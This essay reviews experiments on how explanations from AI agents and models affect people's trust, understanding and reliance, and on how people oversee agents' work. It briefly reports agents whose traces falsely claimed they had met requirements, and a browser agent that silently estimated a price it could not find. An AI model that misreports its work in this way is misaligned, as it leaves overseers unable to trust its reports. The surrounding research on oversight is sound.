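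A company can publish its rules for refusing requests before anyone asks about them. When OpenAI announced an update to its Model Spec, a document about how its models should behave, it wrote that it intended one section to cover all the reasons its models should refuse requests. Publishing such rules is a form of transparency and lets outsiders criticise them. But when an agent refuses someone's request, she still needs an explanation, because she can't tell from a list of every possible reason which one applied.

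## What explanations do to trust and judgement

An explanation can be true and suit the person who asked for it, and she may still misjudge the agent. The traveller may be pleased with her agent's explanation of why it chose a flight, and then approve a booking for the wrong day. Researchers have measured several effects of explanations on people, and an explanation that does well on one measure may do poorly on another.

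### Five outcomes

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | What it would mean for the traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ratings of the explanation, or a choice between two | She likes the explanation |
| Perceived understanding | Asking people how well they understand the agent | She feels she knows why it chose the flight |
| Prediction | Asking what the agent will do in a new case | She correctly expects it to choose a long stopover to save £50 |
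| Trust | Questions about people's attitude to the agent | She would let it book her next trip |
| Appropriate reliance | Comparing what people accept with what is correct | She accepts its good bookings and rejects its bad ones |

Trust and reliance are easy to confuse. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) treats trust as an attitude towards a system and reliance as what people do with its output. The traveller might trust her agent but still check its bookings, or distrust it but accept a booking because she is in a hurry.

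What an explanation should achieve depends on why the person is asking. If she must accept or reject the agent's work, the explanation should help her rely on the agent only when it is right. If she will use the agent again or repair it, the explanation should help her predict what it will do. Her satisfaction with the explanation matters too, because people skip explanations they find tedious. Trust is a poor aim in itself, since a company could raise it by giving a faulty agent charming explanations.

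### A pancake robot and a rescue drone

Winikoff ran an experiment on the explanations that his program draws from goal-plan trees, and measured every outcome in the table except prediction and reliance. He analysed answers from 104 people, each randomly assigned to see full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Each person read descriptions of six actions, three by a robot making pancakes and three by a drone helping a search-and-rescue team. In one scenario, the robot mixes the batter by hand. The full explanation is that it wants to make the mix, wants to make pancakes and has no mixer. The contrastive explanation is only that it has no mixer.

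After each action, people who had seen an explanation rated it and said how well they understood the system. All three groups rated their trust in the system and said whether it had done what it should. At the end, everyone compared the two kinds of explanation for all six actions.

| Outcome | Contrastive compared with full explanations |
|---|---|
| Preference | Preferred for two actions; full explanations preferred for two; no significant difference for two |
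| Rated quality and level of detail | No significant difference |
| Perceived understanding | Higher for one action of six (p = 0.041) |
| Confidence that the system acted correctly | Higher for two actions of six (p = 0.005 and 0.040) |
| Trust | Higher for the robot (p = 0.009) and the drone (p = 0.042) |

Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones, although people did not consistently prefer them. The paper swaps the robot's and the drone's median trust scores for full explanations between two passages, but the contrastive medians are higher either way.

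Neither full nor contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than no explanation. For two actions, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none (p = 0.010 and 0.012). Contrastive explanations showed no such drop. Winikoff speculates that explanations can lower confidence if they are too long or complicated. He compares his result with Kaptein's finding that children followed a diabetes system's suggestions more often when it didn't explain them.

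Some of these results are fragile. Winikoff tested each action separately, and six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one false positive. The single result on understanding could easily be a false positive. He also excluded 27 of the 131 people who had passed the attention checks, because their answers to a short and a long set of trust questions disagreed. That removed a fifth of the sample based on their answers about trust, the attitude he wanted to compare.

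The drone's full explanations may also have deserved less trust. In two scenarios, the drone had accepted a request to deliver supplies, but its full explanation mentioned a task to guide a first responder. A careful reader could have taken this mismatch as a fault in the drone. The contrastive explanations did not mention the guiding task.

Winikoff conjectures that preferences varied so much because a contrastive explanation may disappoint readers if its foil is not the alternative they had in mind. When the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, the foil was flipping it by throwing, so the contrastive explanation was only that the robot had a spatula. Someone who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment would have wanted to know that the first side was ready, which only the full explanation mentioned.

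The case where people most clearly preferred a full explanation also fits this conjecture. The drone had agreed to guide a responder, but its battery was low, so it flew towards a charging station. Most readers would presumably wonder why it didn't go to the responder. The contrastive explanation was that the drone was moving instead of charging because it had not yet reached the station. It left out the low battery. But Winikoff didn't ask people which alternative they had in mind, so the conjecture remains untested.

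People's general trust in technology also correlated with their trust in the robot (0.52) and the drone (0.38). A trust questionnaire therefore partly measures an attitude people had before they read any explanation.

### Explanations on the road

People can also prefer one explanation but perform better with another when they have to act. In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (2015), Koo and colleagues put people in a driving simulator with automatic braking and varied the message they heard just before the car braked. A "how" message described the action ("The car is braking"), and a "why" message gave the reason ("Obstacle ahead"). People drove poorly when they heard only the "how" message. They preferred the "why" message and drove better with it. They drove most safely when they heard both, but they also had more negative feelings.

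A designer who followed people's preferences would have given only the reason, although giving both was safer. The result applies best to agents that warn people before acting. It applies less to the traveller, who reads about a cancellation an hour later and has no split-second decision to make.

Omeiza and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Accountability*, studied explanations of a self-driving car's behaviour. As Winikoff summarises their results, people who received contrastive explanations did not understand the car significantly better than people who received plain "why" explanations, but they were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss. One possible reason is that people judge blame partly by what the car could have done instead, and a contrastive explanation includes such an alternative.

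### Why people accept wrong answers

Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI system's help. The main finding was that explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was correct (cited in Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, 2026).

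Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They ran five studies in which 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit of catching a mistake. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check, people accepted fewer wrong answers. People also over-relied on the AI less when they were paid more for correct answers.

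The two results are compatible if the effect of an explanation depends on how much work it saves the reader. Highlighting the words that influenced a verdict on a review still leaves the reader to judge the review, whereas anyone can follow a proposed route through a maze and see whether it hits a wall. Sunnie Kim and colleagues' *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) is consistent with this. As Palod and colleagues describe it, explanations from language models increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on incorrect ones. For the lamp order, "I chose the cheapest supplier" gives the manager nothing to check, but a list of the quotes received would show her at a glance that there was only one.

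People may also trust an explanation for reasons unrelated to its content. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan and colleagues (2024) gave people with and without a background in AI several kinds of explanation from robots, including one that consisted of numbers. Both groups placed unwarranted faith in the numbers, but for different reasons. Those with an AI background tended to associate numbers with a logical process they could diagnose, even when they couldn't say what the numbers meant. Those without one tended to take numbers they couldn't understand as a sign of intelligence. Technical training therefore doesn't guarantee that someone will read an explanation correctly.

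Systems that divide work among several agents could create a similar effect. Jang and Sundar suggest that labelling an agent as a specialist may lead users to trust its work because of the label. They have no data on this, but it would be easy to test by changing only the labels.

### Experiments with language-model agents

In a study by He and colleagues, 248 people used an assistant built on GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, for six everyday tasks such as paying a credit card bill. For each task, the assistant wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the plans were correct and three were flawed. Among people who couldn't edit the plans, between 81% and 97% trusted each correct plan, and between 79% and 97% trusted each flawed one. Reading the plans evidently gave them little help in telling good ones from bad.

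Part of this miscalibration comes from how the researchers scored it. They asked participants whether carrying out the plan could give a correct outcome, but compared the answers with an expert rating of the plan. One plan with a middling rating worked more than 70% of the time when left unedited, so trusting it was not unreasonable. But another plan, for a currency exchange, put two transactions in one step, and the assistant missed one of them. That plan failed for everyone who left it unedited, though at least 80% of them had trusted it.

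The experiment varied how much control people had, not what explanation they received. Letting people edit plans did not make their trust more accurate, and it lowered the average quality of the plans because some people made correct ones worse.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how people check an agent that uses a web browser. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, the agent had to compare annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. In six runs it couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six people noticed.

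In the second study, people judged finished tasks using three kinds of summary. They recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Several people who accepted wrong answers wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. The tasks differed between the summaries, so task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

The third study compared the ordinary trace with a new display that linked this kind of checklist to the trace. GPT-5 produced the runs, and half of the answers were wrong.

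| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time taken when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People made 48 judgements with each display, so the gain in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgements. The published figures imply that people rejected two fewer correct answers with the new display, but accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either one. They were more confident when accepting wrong answers with the new display, although the sample is too small to estimate that effect precisely.

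The checklist may have contributed. The researchers ticked a requirement if the agent claimed in its trace to have met it, even if the claim was false. A green tick therefore looked like confirmation that the agent had met the requirement, when it only showed that the agent had claimed to.

Other experiments have had more encouraging results. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tested a spreadsheet agent that explains each step where it happens. When describing what the agent had done, people who used it made an average of 4.38 distinct points, compared with 2.94 for an ordinary agent (p = 0.015). This is better evidence of understanding than asking people whether they understand. Some users also said they trusted the agent more because they could inspect its reasoning. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people answered questions about ten traces from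 a coding agent. They found errors and their causes more accurately and quickly with a visual display than with the agent's ordinary log.

But people asked to find an error already know to look for one. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people who programmed with an agent that produced correct code, code with a hidden defect, or code that visibly failed. They readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only general checks that couldn't expose the defect, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. In earlier interviews, one person recalled that an AI citing a non-existent article "snapped me out of it".

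### When lower trust is the right result

When an explanation lowers trust, that is a failure only if the agent deserved more trust. If the purchasing agent had reported that it received only one quote, the manager would probably have trusted it less, and would have been right to.

Winikoff assumes his robot and drone are trustworthy. If they are, people were wrong to lose confidence in them after full explanations. The assumption is reasonable for a robot that flips a pancake when one side is ready, but less so for a drone that flies off to charge after agreeing to guide a responder. A reader might fairly think the drone should have charged first or declined the request. Without an agreed standard for what it should have done, we can't tell whether doubting it was a mistake.

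To tell warranted doubt from unwarranted doubt, researchers have to include both correct and incorrect actions, and show each with and without the explanation. They can then compare how often people accept each kind:

| Correct actions accepted | Wrong actions accepted | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More often | More often | It persuades people |
| Less often | Less often | It makes people more cautious |
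| More often | Less often | It improves their judgement |
| Less often | More often | It misleads them |

If a study includes only correct actions, researchers can't distinguish persuasion from better judgement, because both increase acceptance. They also can't distinguish caution from being misled. Wright and colleagues' convoy experiment included wrong suggestions, so its finding that reasons reduced acceptance of them is informative.

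Palod and colleagues used this design with a language model's answers rather than an agent's actions. They gave people difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers and earned more for correct judgements. The last column shows the acceptance of correct answers minus the acceptance of wrong ones, so a higher number means people were better at telling them apart.

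| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In these figures, the full reasoning increased acceptance of correct answers and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. Only the one-sided argument increased acceptance of both. The figures therefore don't support the conclusion in the paper's abstract that written reasoning makes people accept answers regardless of correctness, and that only arguments on both sides improve their judgement. Arguments on both sides did produce the fewest wrong acceptances, but each percentage is based on about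 100 judgements, so differences of a few points could be chance.

The same experiment shows why satisfaction is a poor substitute for these measures. In 83% of cases, people said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written that argument afterwards. They said the same of the full reasoning in 56.5% of cases. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 67% judged correctly when they didn't find it helpful.

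The share of wrong actions in a study also affects which explanation appears best. If r is the share of actions that are correct, a the share of correct actions that people accept, and b the share of wrong actions that they accept, then

share of correct judgements = r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − b)

When half the answers are correct, people judge about 60% of them correctly after reading arguments on both sides, and 58% after reading the one-sided argument. If 90% of the answers were correct and people accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rates as before, those figures would be 66% and 71%. People who accepted every answer without reading anything would be right 90% of the time. Researchers who test a mostly reliable agent should therefore report a and b separately. They should also consider how much harm each mistake does, because wrongly accepting a cancelled ticket may harm the traveller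 far more than checking a good booking.

Even this design can miss an agent that does the right thing for a bad reason, like the one that booked a well-placed hotel only because it came first in the search results. The traveller should keep that booking but trust the agent less next time. To test whether an explanation helps her see this, researchers would have to follow the good booking with a search that lists a bad hotel first, and ask her to predict the agent's choice before it makes one.
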